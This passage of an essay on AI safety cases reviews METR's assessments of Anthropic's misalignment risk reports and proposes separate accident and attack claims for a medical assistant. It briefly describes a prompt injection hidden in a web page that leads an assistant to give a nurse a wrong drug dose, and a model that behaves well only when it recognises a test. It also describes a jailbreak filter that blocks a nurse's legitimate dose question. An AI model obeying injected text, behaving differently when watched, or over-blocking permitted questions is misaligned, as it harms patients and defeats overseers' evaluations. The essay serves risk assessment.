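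METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

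A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had reached a similar position on older models, agreeing that the risk was low but warning that the tests could miss misaligned reasoning. An argument from limited capability does not depend on a failure rate or on honest behaviour in tests, provided that the model can't hide its capabilities, but it weakens as models become more capable.

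Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks checking companies' safety cases is premature, because their claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute and no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence first, so that other scientists can judge it. METR's review supports this, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Publishing evidence would not settle every dispute, but outsiders can do little to assess a claim such as "somewhat unlikely" without it.

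### Separate claims for accidents and attacks

The gas plant's safety case could state a burst frequency for hardware failures and, separately, the kind of attacker that the plant can resist. The company with the assistant can divide its case in the same way:

| | Accident claim | Attack claim |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A wrong drug dose | A recipe for toxic gas |
| What the company states | At most three dangerous answers per million dose questions from hospitals | A novice needs about 60 extra days to get round the safeguards, and the company closes a published jailbreak within a month |
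| Evidence | A million checked answers to such questions, none of them dangerous | Red-team results, rewards for reported jailbreaks, practice runs of the response |
| When the company must look again | A new version of the model, or new kinds of user | A new jailbreak, or a tool that makes finding one faster |

Neither claim amounts to an integrity level. A general assistant would probably belong in IEC's class III, for which no known methods are enough. The claims can still inform a hospital's or regulator's decisions, because each can be supported by a suitable kind of evidence and it is known what would make each one stop being valid.

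Combining the two figures into one annual risk would make both less useful, because the total would depend on how many people try an attack, which is the least certain number in the calculation. A change in the experts' guess about poisoners could then hide a real improvement in the answers to nurses.

Some failures are easy to misclassify. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a web page about a drug, and the assistant reads the page while answering a nurse and gives the wrong dose. The nurse did nothing unusual, but the failure falls under the attack claim because an attacker chose the input. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test also belongs under that claim, because its clean test record puts no limit on how often it fails outside the test. For such a model, the company would need other evidence, such as monitoring in use with the power to withdraw the model, or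 proof that the model is not capable of the harm.

Work on one claim can also weaken the other. The daily filter updates against new jailbreaks change the system that the nurses use. A filter updated to block questions about lethal quantities of a drug may also block a nurse who urgently needs to know whether a patient has had too much. The company therefore has to repeat at least part of the dose test after each update, but it probably can't check a million answers a day. It could run a smaller test every day and the full test for each new version of the model, and state the weaker limit between full tests. If the smaller test finds no errors in 10,000 answers to dose questions, that limit is three errors in 10,000 answers.
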